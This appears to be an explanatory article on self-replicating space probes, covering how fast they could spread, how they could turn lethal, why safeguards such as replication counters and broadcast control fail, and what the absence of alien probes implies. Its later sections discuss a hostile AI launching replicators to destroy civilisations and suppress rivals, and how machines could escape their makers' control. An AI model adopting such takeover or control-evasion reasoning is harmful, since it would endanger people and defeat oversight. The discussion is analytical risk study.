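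This design is very demanding because the expanders would have to fuse light elements into the heavier ones they are made of and keep up their speed for billions of years. Olson suggested engines powered by microscopic black holes. He described self-reproduction and travel over cosmological distances as essential assumptions, and said the model would need major changes if either proved impossible.

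If several civilisations expand, the fastest have the advantage in the model, even when they are much rarer than slow ones. In his essay *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson compared two sets of probes travelling at 50% and 51% of the speed of light. The faster set reaches the nearest large galaxy about 100,000 years ahead, which may be enough time to occupy all of it. Giving the slower set a head start of a few centuries would make no difference.

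Olson expected very fast probes to fill the Milky Way in less than a million years and the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies around it, in 20 million. The expansion of the universe eventually stops the spread at galaxies now about 16 billion light years away. Much slower probes could also leave the galaxy. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) counts about 500 galaxies like the Milky Way within a billion years' travel at 0.1*c*.

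### Reasons for slower or patchier spread

The longest estimate comes from William Newman and Carl Sagan, who studied settlers moving from one planet to the next. They found that a civilisation with no population growth would take 13 billion years to reach Earth, according to *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (Cotta and Morales, 2009). Crowding pushes these settlers outward, so they barely move if their numbers stay level. Probes don't need to wait for a planet to fill up, and Cotta and Morales accepted that they could travel much faster than a wave of settlers. In a later reply to Tipler, Sagan and Newman argued that a prudent civilisation would never build self-replicating probes because the copies might become dangerous. That is a reason to expect fewer launches, but it would not slow a probe once it was launched.

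The physicist Geoffrey Landis suggested that expansion might stall and leave gaps. In his model, each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being one that sends out ships; otherwise it never does. With about five neighbours in range, colonies that stay at home eventually surround those that send ships. Wiley let colonies die out or switch between staying at home and sending ships. He found that either modification was enough to reopen the surrounding barrier, and expansion then filled the whole simulated grid.

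Machines are harder to contain because if one probe lands where it cannot find the right materials, others can fly past it to the next star. The spread continues as long as each probe has, on average, more than one successful descendant. If each probe launches two copies, more than half must succeed, but if each launches twenty, the required share falls to just over one in twenty. Freitas's factory could replace a hundred lost ships in less than 70 years if it first grew for the extra 500 years.

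Extra probes help only if the failures are random. If a vital part always wears out after 80 years, every probe on a 100-year flight will fail, however many are sent. A 100-year flight is about twice as long as the Voyagers have been in space. Nicholson and Forgan cite modelling by Daniel Cartin in which component failures hampered a fleet exploring only the Sun's neighbourhood, and a larger fleet did not fully solve the problem.

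In *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), the philosopher Kent Peacock raised a more general doubt, based on a statistical pattern. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists who publish *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². Peacock proposed that the number of species surviving *n* threats to their existence falls similarly, and that the same could apply to von Neumann probes. The probes might multiply exponentially at first, but few would survive in the long run.

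Losses of this kind would not stop the spread if each probe faced separate dangers. Thirty doublings turn one probe into about a billion. If a fraction 0.6/*n*² of them survived *n* threats, using Lotka's figures, about 700,000 would remain after 30 threats. Peacock's argument is more convincing for a threat that hits every copy at once, such as an inherited design flaw, because the whole programme then gets only one chance to survive it. Peacock accepted that some probes might still spread widely through a galaxy.

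The astrophysicist Robin Corbet argued in *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) that exploration may stop being worthwhile. After a probe has visited thousands of small red stars, visiting another adds little knowledge, but there is still a risk that some of the machines will attack their makers. Corbet also expected technology to level off not far above the present human level. Under these conditions, civilisations would launch fewer probes or program them to stop at some point.

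This applies to explorers who want knowledge, but a machine that collects matter gains as much from its thousandth star as from its first, and it would continue unless its makers had given it a limit. A single civilisation that sent self-replicating probes would be enough to fill the galaxy, and Corbet acknowledged that the weakest part of the argument may be the assumption that every civilisation gives up exploring or never wants to send them.

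### Which assumptions matter most

Cruise speed and replication time affect how long probes need to cross the galaxy less than one might expect. Even at Voyager's speed, the crossing takes 1.8 billion years, less than a fifth of the galaxy's age. Most published estimates therefore agree that self-replicating probes could have crossed the galaxy many times over, which is why the absence of alien probes puzzles astronomers.

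All the fast estimates depend much more on whether the probes work at all than on how fast they fly. A probe must achieve full closure, which no machine has yet done, using whatever rock it finds. It must also still work after a flight of at least a century, and do both at almost every stop. If probes consistently fail at either, the expansion stops after a few hops. The intergalactic estimates also require probes that can survive for millions of years and brake from at least half the speed of light.

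On human timescales, how far the probes spread depends greatly on their speed and replication time. Olson expected machines to occupy every star visible to the naked eye within a thousand years of launch, which requires a front moving close to the speed of light. At 0.017*c*, the front would travel 17 light years in that time and reach only a few dozen stars.

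## How self-replicating machines could become lethal

A probe that copied itself at every star in the galaxy might harm nobody. It could dig up part of a small moon, send its observations home and launch its copies. Such machines could come to kill people in four main ways: somebody could build them as weapons, copying errors could change what they do, they could pursue a harmless goal without limit, or a hostile AI could send them.

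### Deliberate weapons

A berserker is a von Neumann probe that seeks out and destroys life or civilisations. The name comes from stories by the science fiction writer Fred Saberhagen, the first of which appeared in 1963, according to the Centauri Dreams website's introduction to Marinko's *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026). In the stories, berserkers are automated warships that outlived the war they were built for and keep killing everything they find.

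The novelist Charlie Stross argued that one malicious builder would be enough to sterilise the galaxy. He called such builders "griefers", a gamers' word for players who enjoy ruining the game for others. Cooper, in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, breaks the plan into four steps:

1. The griefers build a von Neumann probe.
2. The probe finds a star with plenty of planetary mass and turns the planets into a swarm of solar-powered computers that captures all the star's light.
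3. The swarm searches nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen in a planet's atmosphere or artificial radio signals.
4. If it finds any, it fires an array of lasers powered by the whole output of its star. The beam has a range of hundreds of light years.

Cooper writes that the beam could destroy a planet the size of Earth in less than an hour. The planet itself would stay intact, because the Sun's entire output for an hour is under a hundredth of the energy needed to pull Earth apart. But ten seconds of that output would be enough to boil the oceans away and kill the planet's inhabitants. If each beam reached 300 light years, arming a few tens of thousands of the galaxy's 100 billion or more stars could be enough to cover the whole galaxy.

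Stross's argument becomes stronger as the number of possible builders grows. If each of *N* civilisations independently has a probability *p* of launching berserkers, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is 63% for 1,000 civilisations and 99% for 5,000. Similar reasoning applies to groups within a single civilisation. In *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, Forgan (2019) doubts that a ban on self-replicating probes would hold, because civilisations are rarely united and a handful of people might eventually be able to build one.

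The economist Robin Hanson doubted that griefers alone could keep a galaxy empty. He thought they would sometimes switch to rapid growth in a region they seemed to control, and that once one group had grown enough, competing griefers would have little chance of stopping it. This is a good objection to Stross's picture of a galaxy that stays silent until the stars go out. But machines that fill a region with copies of themselves are still dangerous to anyone who lives there.

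Berserkers would also endanger their makers. A weapon that attacks every technological civilisation would have to recognise and spare the one that built it, including colonies founded thousands of years after launch. Any recognition signal would have to stay secret for just as long. A government that wanted its people to survive would therefore have a strong reason not to build berserkers, but Stross's argument requires only one reckless or indifferent builder.

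### Copying errors and selection

The second route doesn't require anyone to intend harm. According to *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), small copying mistakes would produce slightly different probes, but a larger mistake might produce probes that no longer recognise their parent as one of their own. Those probes would then treat the parent as material to consume.

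Selection could make such a change common. If copies differ and pass on their differences, the variants that leave the most working descendants come to outnumber the rest. For example, a probe that lost its instruction to stop after two copies would leave more descendants than one that kept it.

Suppose that a machine's description is *L* bits long and that each bit has an independent probability *μ* of being copied wrongly. The probability of a copy with no errors is

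*Q* = (1 − *μ*)^*L*.

The expected number of errors per copy is *μL*. The table shows what different error rates mean for a description of 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. The first, second and fourth rates come from *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben's study of how to control self-replicating machines on the Moon.

| Error rate per bit | Expected errors per copy | Chance of a perfect copy | Chance of no errors after 1,000 generations |
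|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ (human DNA) | 10,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁹ (routine in space systems) | 1,000 | practically zero | practically zero |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0.37 | practically zero |
| 10⁻¹⁵ (Ellery and Eiben's target) | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

Even at the target error rate, few lineages would cross the galaxy unchanged. The crossing takes 10,000 hops of 10 light years each, and the chance that a lineage's description still had no errors at the end would be about 1 in 22,000.

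A simple remedy is to store three copies of the description and take a majority vote on each bit. An error then gets through only if at least two of the three copies are wrong at the same place. The probability of this is about 3*μ*², or 3 × 10⁻³⁰, per bit, and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ each time a machine copies the whole description. If 100 billion probes each copied their description once, the chance of even one error would be about 3 in 10 million. Without voting, about 100 million of the copies would contain a new error.

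The machine would have to repair all three copies every time it replicated, and regularly during long flights, or errors would build up until two copies were wrong in the same place. These repairs would not take many resources, since Ellery and Eiben note that the resources needed for error correction grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

However, the calculation covers only independent errors in stored data. If the original design has a flaw, all three copies contain it, so voting preserves it. The circuits that read the description or count the votes can fail, and a worn machine tool can make a defective part from a correct plan. Voting also can't catch changes that machines make to their own programs, because the copier treats the new version as correct. Ellery and Eiben would prevent such changes by fixing the settings of each machine's neural network before the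 machine starts work. But printed circuits vary slightly, so each network needs some adjustment after it is made, and the mechanism for adjusting it might also allow unwanted learning.

### Why errors may kill a lineage first

The biologist Axel Kowald studied the hardware problem in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), which compares a probe's machinery with the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so faulty ribosomes build faultier ones. Below a critical accuracy, the faults grow with each generation until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, as it normally does in living cells.

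In the same way, slightly inaccurate machines could build less accurate ones even if every bit of their plans remained correct. Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which each generation keeps a fraction *q* of the previous one's function. After *n* generations, the remaining function *S* and the replication time *T* are

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ and *T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*_d),

where *S*_d is the level at which replication stops and *k* sets the overall speed. Kowald assumed a 5% loss per generation, a breakdown at 10% of full function and a first replication time of 500 years. The probes flew at a hundredth of the speed of light between stars 5 light years apart.

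The probes took 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 years to cover the next 100. Replication stopped after about 45 generations, so the probes could never get beyond 225 light years from home. Without the loss of function, they would have reached that distance in 45,000 years.

The result assumes that function always declines. Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid an error catastrophe, but argues that they would have no reason to, because extra precision takes time and equipment, and people with finite lives want results from nearby stars soon. This may be true of explorers, but a builder who wanted permanent control of a region, or a machine that did not expect to die, might well accept the extra time and equipment. Engineers can also make things more accurate than the tools they start with. For instance, machinists can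 produce very flat surfaces by scraping or grinding three rough plates against each other in turn.

Kowald's model still helps explain why a lineage might die out before it became dangerous. To turn a survey probe into a berserker, errors would have to give it weapons and a way to find targets without damaging its ability to mine, refine, build and fly. Almost all random changes to a complicated machine make it worse. Ellery and Eiben suggest designing machines so that every mutation makes them fail. Some self-copying programs in Avida, a computer simulation of evolution, are this fragile, because every possible change to their code stops them from replicating.

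A copying error can remove a restraint much more easily than it can create a weapon. One damaged instruction could disable a machine's limit on copying or its rule against mining inhabited worlds, and the machine would otherwise work as before. Copying errors therefore seem more likely to produce machines that consume too much than machines that hunt people.

### Predator and prey probes

Forgan modelled what would happen if some mutants survived and preyed on other probes. He thought they might do so because another probe is probably the cheapest source of parts. The model contains 500 stars in the region of the Milky Way thought most suitable for life, linked in a network along which probes can travel. Each star has *R* prey and *P* predators, both counted in thousands. Apart from arrivals and departures, their numbers change according to

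d*R*/d*t* = *bR*(1 − *R*/*K*) − *aRP*

d*P*/d*t* = *cRP* − *mP*.

Prey copy themselves at rate *b* until they approach *K*, the largest number the star can support. Predators destroy prey at a rate that depends on *a* and on how often the two meet. Each meeting also helps the predators multiply, at rate *c*, and predators break down at rate *m*. Biologists use equations of this kind, called Lotka-Volterra equations, to model populations of animals such as foxes and rabbits.

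With a single star and no limit on prey, both populations rose and fell in a cycle of 8.6 million years. When Forgan set the limit, *K*, at 20,000 prey, the swings died away. For the values he chose, the populations settle at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators. The full network behaved similarly. When very few probes left each star, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but reached similar numbers. Swings persisted when prey multiplied faster at some stars than at others. Large numbers of prey survived in every version.

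Wiley expects some of the original probes to survive because they spread outward in all directions, while predators appear later and also have to stop to copy themselves. Faster predators might overtake the original probes on one side of the expanding region, but not on every side at once. The 2022 paper finds shortcomings in Forgan's assumptions and equations but also concludes that predators would not eliminate the other probes.

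The model does not show how likely predators are to evolve, because Forgan started it with both kinds of probe at the first star. It also assumes that raw materials never run out. But if the reason for predation is correct, a human settlement would be attractive prey, because it would contain refined metals and finished machinery. The results also suggest that predators might not die out for lack of prey, in which case they could threaten settlers for hundreds of millions of years.

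### Harmless goals without a limit

A machine can be lethal while working exactly as designed. One example is Bostrom's calculating device, which uses up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem. A less extreme example is a mining probe told to produce as much metal as possible. If its makers forgot to exclude inhabited worlds, the probe would mine them too.

Self-replicating machines would probably consume asteroids first, because lifting material off a planet takes far more energy, so settlers on asteroids would be in danger before anyone on Earth. But machines that had doubled 55 times to consume the asteroid belt would need only 11 or 12 more doublings to match the mass of Earth, which is about 2,500 times that of the belt.

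Energy would hold them back for longer. Dismantling Earth would take at least 40 million years with only the sunlight that falls on it, but about a week with the Sun's whole output, ignoring waste heat. Machines taking Earth apart for its metal would therefore benefit from building a swarm of solar collectors first, and the swarm alone could kill people. If it blocked a third of Earth's sunlight, the average temperature would fall by almost 30°C.

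Most discussion of runaway consumption has been about much smaller machines. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) calculated how fast it could happen.

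If growth had no other limits, a replicator of 70 million atoms that copied itself every 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in about two hours. Freitas then considered what would slow it down:

- **Travel.** Replicators carried by the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover Earth from one release site. If somebody released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites, they would need only six hours.
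- **Materials.** The designs Freitas examined used far more sulphur than living things or rocks contain. Waiting for enough of it could make replication up to 41 times slower.
- **Heat.** Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of replicators would release about 100 megajoules. To keep the warming to about 4°C, they would have to spread the process over some 20 months. Faster replicators would heat the planet more and be easier to detect.

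Heat is the most important of these limits because a determined attacker could not avoid it by using more release sites. Even with this limit, people would have very little time to respond. Freitas calculated that if the average surface temperature could rise no higher than 27°C, heat would start to slow the replicators when they had converted only 0.001% of the biosphere. They would convert the rest in about seven more months. Early detection would therefore save people only if they already had a defence.

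The limits apply to machines that feed on life. Freitas thought ordinary rock was a poor target for them because it contains very little usable energy and a thousandth as much carbon as living matter. But a larger machine made mostly of metal would gain little from eating forests, and in space it could get its energy from sunlight.

Grey goo is also unlikely to start by accident. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, says that one tiny machine would have to move through the environment, protect itself with a shell, carry and read its own plans, break down unfamiliar chemicals, and build copies of itself from the products. The Center saw almost no military or commercial use for such a machine, but thought that somebody might build one for blackmail or out of irresponsible curiosity.

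Drexler later argued that molecular-scale manufacturing does not require self-replicating machines. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, describes factories that do not copy themselves as simpler and more efficient, and complains that fear of grey goo had distracted people from more serious issues. He and Chris Phoenix still wanted a ban on anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. His argument that self-replication is unnecessary is weaker for space, where distance from Earth gives engineers a reason to want machines that can copy themselves and use local materials.

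### Machines sent by a hostile AI

A hostile AI could make replicators lethal deliberately, without a copying error or a badly worded instruction. It could design them for its own purposes, choose their targets and send them new instructions by radio or laser. To prevent people from building a rival AI, it might also search for small colonies that a mining probe could miss.

An online discussion, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, considers an extreme version in which an AI grinds up whole worlds for resources. One suggestion is that the AI could launch a single microscopic seed at 99.9% of the speed of light. Even if people 100 light years away could detect something so small, they would see the launch little more than a month before the seed arrived.

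The absence of any observed alien AI is the usual reason for doubting the danger, but it is weak evidence about what an AI built on Earth might do. Lewis (2015) argues in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the great filter* that if hostile AI often destroyed civilisations like ours, we should have observed such an AI or been wiped out by one. One reply in the online discussion is that people can exist to ask the question only where the machines have not yet arrived.

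A more practical doubt is whether an AI could control its copies. It could keep their goals identical with the same error correction that people might use, but copies that learned could still change their plans. If it sent a question to a probe at Proxima Centauri, it would wait more than eight years for an answer. An AI that feared rivals might therefore send only simple machines to other stars, or none at all. It would have much less reason for caution inside the solar system, where radio signals take minutes or hours.

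### Safeguards and how they fail

One safeguard is a counter that drops by one at each generation and stops replication at zero. Human cells have a similar limit. Their telomeres, stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes, shorten when a cell divides, and most human cells stop after around 50 divisions. If each generation travels 10 light years, a limit of 50 generations would keep probes within 500 light years of home. It would do much less to limit their numbers, since 50 doublings turn one machine into about 10¹⁵.

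Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, finds that counters that limit replication are vulnerable to runaway replication, as in cancer. In 85 to 90% of human tumours, the cells make an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, which lets them keep dividing. Similarly, a probe with a stuck counter would keep replicating after the others had stopped, and would have the remaining materials to itself. Majority voting could protect the stored number but not the circuit that subtracts one from it.

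Another approach is to withhold materials the machines need. Ellery and Eiben propose supplying sodium and chlorine only from Earth, because both are scarce on the Moon and the machines need them to make glass, magnets and other parts. A second restriction would cover tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which would come from controlled mines near the lunar south pole. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt would not work on Mars. Supply depots would also become bottlenecks as the number of machines grew, and machines able to redesign themselves might find substitutes. These supply lines also could not reach an interstellar probe.

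People would have more control if the machines could do other work but only one guarded central factory could build them, because closing it would end production. But Ellery and Eiben reject this as impractical because it removes most of the benefit of self-replication.

In a broadcast architecture, a transmitter sends the machines each step, so they don't store their own plans and replication stops when the signal stops. Freitas calls this inherently safe, and it could work well inside a factory or on the Moon. But anyone who captured or imitated the transmitter would control the machines, and a machine with enough memory could record the instructions and reuse them. Near another star, a probe would have to carry its own transmitter, so people on Earth could no longer switch it off quickly.

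Encrypted blueprints could prevent accidental changes. The machine would check a digital signature before building anything, and the check would fail if even one bit had changed. However, the machine would need the key to read its own plans, so someone who captured it might be able to extract the key. The check also depends on hardware that can break or that a builder can leave out. Encryption would also preserve a design that was dangerous from the start.

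Combining safeguards would make an accident much less likely, as long as no single fault could disable them all. Ellery and Eiben still expect some evolutionary change in any growing population, and warn that partial control can be worse than none because it offers "an illusion of control".

Someone building a dangerous self-replicating machine on purpose could leave out the safeguards. Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves outside a controlled setting, but he and Merkle accept that legal bans would not stop every criminal or government. They oppose a ban on all research into molecular manufacturing because it would hold back the people working on defences while others continued in secret. They prefer to ban the most dangerous designs, watch for violations and prepare defences.

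## What the absence of alien probes says about lethal ones

Nobody has found an alien probe, although the galaxy is old enough for slow machines to have crossed it many times. Astronomers call this the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reportedly asked colleagues where everybody was. The absence of probes is the only evidence from beyond Earth about what happens when civilisations build self-replicating machines.

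Hart reasoned in 1975 that if spacefaring civilisations were common, at least one should have settled the solar system long ago. He estimated that crossing the galaxy would take at most 2 million years, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), which is a small fraction of the Sun's age of 4.6 billion years. Tipler's 1980 paper, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, strengthened this argument with self-replicating probes, which would go on spreading even if settlers lost interest. Wiley adds that new civilisations should keep appearing, so probes should still be arriving today.

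Suppose that *N* civilisations arose early enough to reach the solar system, and that each had an independent probability *p* of sending probes that people would have noticed by now. The chance of seeing nothing is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*Np*).

Here *N* is the number of civilisations and *p* is the chance that each sends probes we would notice. If *Np* were 3, the chance of seeing no probes would be only 5%, so *Np* is probably smaller than 3. With a million civilisations, *p* would have to be below about 3 in a million. The absence of probes limits only the product *Np*, so civilisations may be rare, or there may be many that almost never send probes we would notice.

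Whether people would have noticed alien probes depends on how much the probes copy themselves. Probes with no limit on copying would have used up the asteroid belt, and its absence would be obvious. A probe that copied itself once from a corner of an asteroid and moved on could easily have gone unnoticed. At a 2020 lecture on the paradox by the economist James Miller, an audience member objected that biologists still find new animals in Manhattan, so it seems early to rule out probes on the small bodies of the solar system (reported on the blog Speculative Nonfiction, 2020).

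If a search has a probability *s* of finding a probe that is there, an empty result multiplies the odds of a probe by 1 − *s*. With *s* at 1%, a 50% probability that a probe is there falls only to 49.7%. For machines that consume everything, *s* is close to 1, so the probability falls almost to zero. An empty result is therefore strong evidence that no runaway replicator has reached the solar system, but only weak evidence against small, inconspicuous probes.

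### Few civilisations, failing probes or cautious builders

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes*, assumed that such probes are possible and was left with three explanations for why we have not seen any: other civilisations do not exist, they all die young, or their probes are already watching Earth without interfering (the zoo hypothesis). Barlow preferred the first. Astronomers have often assumed that 1 to 10% of planets with life go on to produce a civilisation, but many evolutionary biologists expect far fewer.

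In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg argues that the paradox comes from overconfidence about such numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the galaxy contains 10,000 civilisations besides ours and a 50% chance that it contains none. The average is 5,000, which makes finding no other civilisations seem astonishing, even though there was a 50% chance that none existed. Sandberg and two colleagues found a large probability of little or no alien life even when they used the optimistic estimates in the literature.

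Probes may also be too hard to build well. Kowald proposes that we see none because faults accumulate as they replicate, which would confine every civilisation's probes to a small region around it. But a single civilisation willing to put more resources into accurate machines could still fill the galaxy.

Or civilisations able to build such probes may choose not to, as Sagan and Newman suggested in their reply to Tipler. They thought unchecked probes would have consumed most of the galaxy's mass by now, and Universe Today reports that they expected an advanced civilisation to destroy any it met. Catching every probe, though, would take a force nearly as widespread as the probes, and nobody has observed one. According to Ellery, the debate between Sagan and Tipler ended without a clear winner.

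How much we should worry about lethal machines depends on why we see no alien probes. If civilisations are rare, we can't infer from the absence of probes how dangerous the machines are, because nobody has tried them. If probes always break down, the machines are less dangerous than they seem. If everyone else has held back, many civilisations have independently judged the machines too dangerous to build.

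### The berserker hypothesis

A fourth reading is that berserkers keep the galaxy quiet. In *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), the physicist and novelist David Brin judged explanations of the paradox partly by a principle he called non-exclusiveness, which holds that civilisations will vary unless something forces them to be alike. An explanation is therefore weak if it needs every civilisation to do the same thing independently. If each of 1,000 civilisations had a 99% chance of destroying itself, the chance that all would do so is about 1 in 23,000.

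The berserker hypothesis avoids this problem because a single civilisation's launch can wipe out all the others. Brin supposed that perhaps one civilisation in 10,000 is paranoid or hates outsiders. Its machines would destroy other civilisations soon after they discovered radio, however common life was and however keen those civilisations were to travel. Science Frontiers quotes him as saying that only two hypotheses fit both the observations and non-exclusiveness, and that both are "depressing to consider". One is berserkers, which he calls deadly probes, and the other is that waves of settlers exhaust the worlds they occupy and leave a wasteland.

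The astronomer Milan Ćirković reached a similar view in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009). He considers both malevolent builders and mutated probes, and in either case the builders have since vanished or gone into hiding. Malevolent builders would have to be among the first civilisations in the galaxy, since otherwise another would have spread before them. Ćirković thinks gamma-ray bursts, which are enormous explosions of radiation, explain the silence better. They could have set life back across much of the galaxy at once, and astronomers have some idea how they work, whereas nobody knows how berserkers would work.

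Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives a reason why even a frightened civilisation might launch lethal probes. He treats first contact as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. Attacking is the better choice only if the two sides meet once. An attacker that failed to destroy its target completely, or was seen by a third civilisation, would face the consequences in later encounters.

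### Why Earth has been spared

Oxygen, a sign of life, began to build up in Earth's atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and an alien telescope could detect it from many light years away. At the example speed of one crossing every 6 million years, berserkers that looked for oxygen could have crossed the galaxy 400 times since then. Brin points out in *Xenology* that Earth had only primitive microbes for two billion years, so visitors who were careless with their rubbish could have changed the whole history of life. He sees no sign that this happened, and the asteroids look untouched too.

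However, berserkers leave no observers on the planets they sterilise. If they killed all life on 99% of living planets, everyone who asked why their planet had been spared would live on the remaining 1%. They could not infer from their survival alone whether berserkers existed. Ćirković allows for such survivors, since malfunctioning berserkers might miss some regions.

This selection effect does not explain why people appeared so late. Suppose berserkers wiped out life on 90% of the remaining inhabited planets every billion years. A planet where intelligence took four billion years to evolve would be 100 times less likely to survive long enough than one where it took two billion. Most observers would therefore live on planets where intelligence evolved faster, unless evolution that fast were more than 100 times rarer. Intelligence on Earth took roughly four billion years. This is some evidence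 against berserkers that target any kind of life, but its strength depends on a guess about how often intelligence evolves faster.

Berserkers that respond only to radio are much harder to rule out. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, imagined probes that head for any new source of radio signals and bomb it. Earth has been sending out strong signals for only about 90 years. If the nearest berserker is *d* light years away and its weapon travels at speed *v*, the attack comes

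*d*(1 + *c*/*v*) years

after the first signal leaves, where *c* is the speed of light. The table compares the distance that Earth's survival has already ruled out with the distance within which berserkers would have to be waiting to stop a civilisation in time. It assumes that a civilisation takes 500 years to get from its first strong signals to its first interstellar probe, and that the galaxy's disc is 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick.

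| Weapon | Earth's survival rules out a berserker within | To strike in 500 years, one must wait within | Bases needed to cover the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at 0.1*c* | 8 light years | 45 light years | at least 20 million |
| Probe at 0.5*c* | 30 light years | 167 light years | at least 400,000 |
| Laser beam | 45 light years | 250 light years | at least 120,000 |

If the nearest base lies at a random point inside the necessary distance, the chance that it is already close enough to have struck Earth is (90/500)³, or about 0.6%. Earth's survival so far is therefore almost no evidence against berserkers of this kind. They would have little difficulty detecting their targets. Corbet cites an estimate that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, might detect a civilisation like ours from about 650 light years away.

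### What would keep the berserkers going

The machines would have to keep this up for billions of years without leaving visible traces. They would need to copy themselves only often enough to replace worn-out bases, keeping about one base for every few thousand stars if their attack probes travelled at 0.1*c*. If they copied themselves at every star, there would be one in the solar system, and it would have had decades to act on Earth's broadcasts. It could be waiting for a later trigger, such as the launch of an interstellar probe. That would still protect the galaxy from rivals, but it would not explain why radio telescopes detect nothing from civilisations that have not yet launched one.

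Selection would work against such restraint, and after billions of years the galaxy might be full of mutants whose mining was easy to see. To prevent this, the berserkers would need nearly perfect error correction, or would have to hunt down their own mutants as well.

To explain the silence, berserkers also could not live by eating other probes. Large numbers of prey survived in Forgan's model, and some of them should have reached the solar system. The berserkers would have to live on rock and starlight, kill everything that competes with them and never grow beyond the numbers they need. Physics allows this, but it is a far more specific design than "one paranoid civilisation" suggests. If civilisations are rare, that explains the same silence without any such design.

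### Hostile AI and visible expansion

Some people suggest that civilisations disappear because they build a hostile AI but, as Lewis objected, we should then have noticed the AI itself. If it wanted energy, its swarms of solar collectors would give off waste heat. Astronomers searched for galaxies dominated by such heat with an infrared space telescope and found no obvious case. Michael Garrett's proposal that AI ends civilisations before they can settle other worlds faces the same problem.

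The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever stops almost all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space the "great filter". A catastrophe that leaves an expanding AI behind does not stop visible expansion, so it cannot be the filter. Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, therefore treats hostile AI and the great filter as dangers of which humanity faces at most one, so anything that made one more likely would make the other less likely. Miller builds models in which people could still find evidence for both dangers, and suggests that finding both kinds of evidence might be a reason for more optimism.

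An AI might also destroy its makers and then stay at home, either because it has finished its task or because it breaks down without them. This surely could happen once, but to explain the silence it would have to happen nearly every time, even though the AIs of different civilisations would have different goals.

Another possibility is that the machines are expanding so fast that almost nobody sees them coming. If the front moves at speed *v*, light from its starting point reaches an observer before the front does, but only for the last part of the wait. That part is

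1 − *v*/*c*

of the time between launch and arrival. At 0.5*c* the expansion is visible for half the wait, and at 0.99*c* for only 1% of it. After that the observer is probably dead. Most of the observers who exist at any time would therefore see an empty sky, even if machines were already filling distant galaxies.

Hostile AI is compatible with the absence of alien probes but does not explain it. A lethal machine that left another star in the Milky Way a billion years ago at close to the speed of light would have arrived long before there were people. People can exist only if no such machine started close enough and early enough. Civilisations able to build one must therefore be rare or recent in this part of the universe, for some reason other than hostile AI.

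### Quiet expansion by AI

The expansion could also be hard to see. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that civilisations that can run automated industry in space would send out small, discreet probes instead of fleets. A 10-kilogram probe at 0.01*c* has about as much kinetic energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. A civilisation could launch one a year for 10,000 years and reach every star within 100 light years. The probes would carry archives, instruments and perhaps genomes, and would be dormant most of the time.

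Ivliev wrote partly in reply to the astronomer Sergei Popov, who suggested that civilisations run with the help of rational AI would see large-scale expansion as a waste. Ivliev agrees that an AI might reject empires and heroic voyages, but thinks at least some civilisations would still want a backup copy of what they know, for the same reason Musk gives for an archive on Mars. He therefore sees four possible explanations for the missing probes: nobody nearby ever reached this stage, the probes are very sparse, they are too small for present searches to find, or every civilisation has some rule against sending them. He prefers the first because it does not require many civilisations to behave alike.

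He states the case for sending probes as *pV* > *c*, where *V* is the value of the civilisation's survival, *p* the probability of losing everything in one place, and *c* here the cost of the programme. Since the cost is tiny, almost any risk at home seems to justify it. But the formula leaves out the danger of the probes themselves. If they remove a share *r* of the risk at home and have a probability *q* of causing a catastrophe of their own, the condition becomes

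*prV* > *c* + *qV*.

When *c* is negligible, the condition reduces to *pr* > *q*. A civilisation should send even very cheap probes only if they remove more risk than they add.

Ivliev argues that a civilisation could address the danger by limiting replication. It could ban open-ended copying but let each probe make two or three others, with regular checks and a way for the senders to shut any of them down. This is a fair reply to Sagan and Newman, who objected to machines that copy themselves without limit, but it weakens as the programme grows. Ivliev's 10,000 first probes become as many as a billion within a few million years, over 11 to 17 generations. A command to a probe 1,000 light years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, so each of the billion machines would have to limit its own copying without outside help.

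### Traces to look for in the solar system

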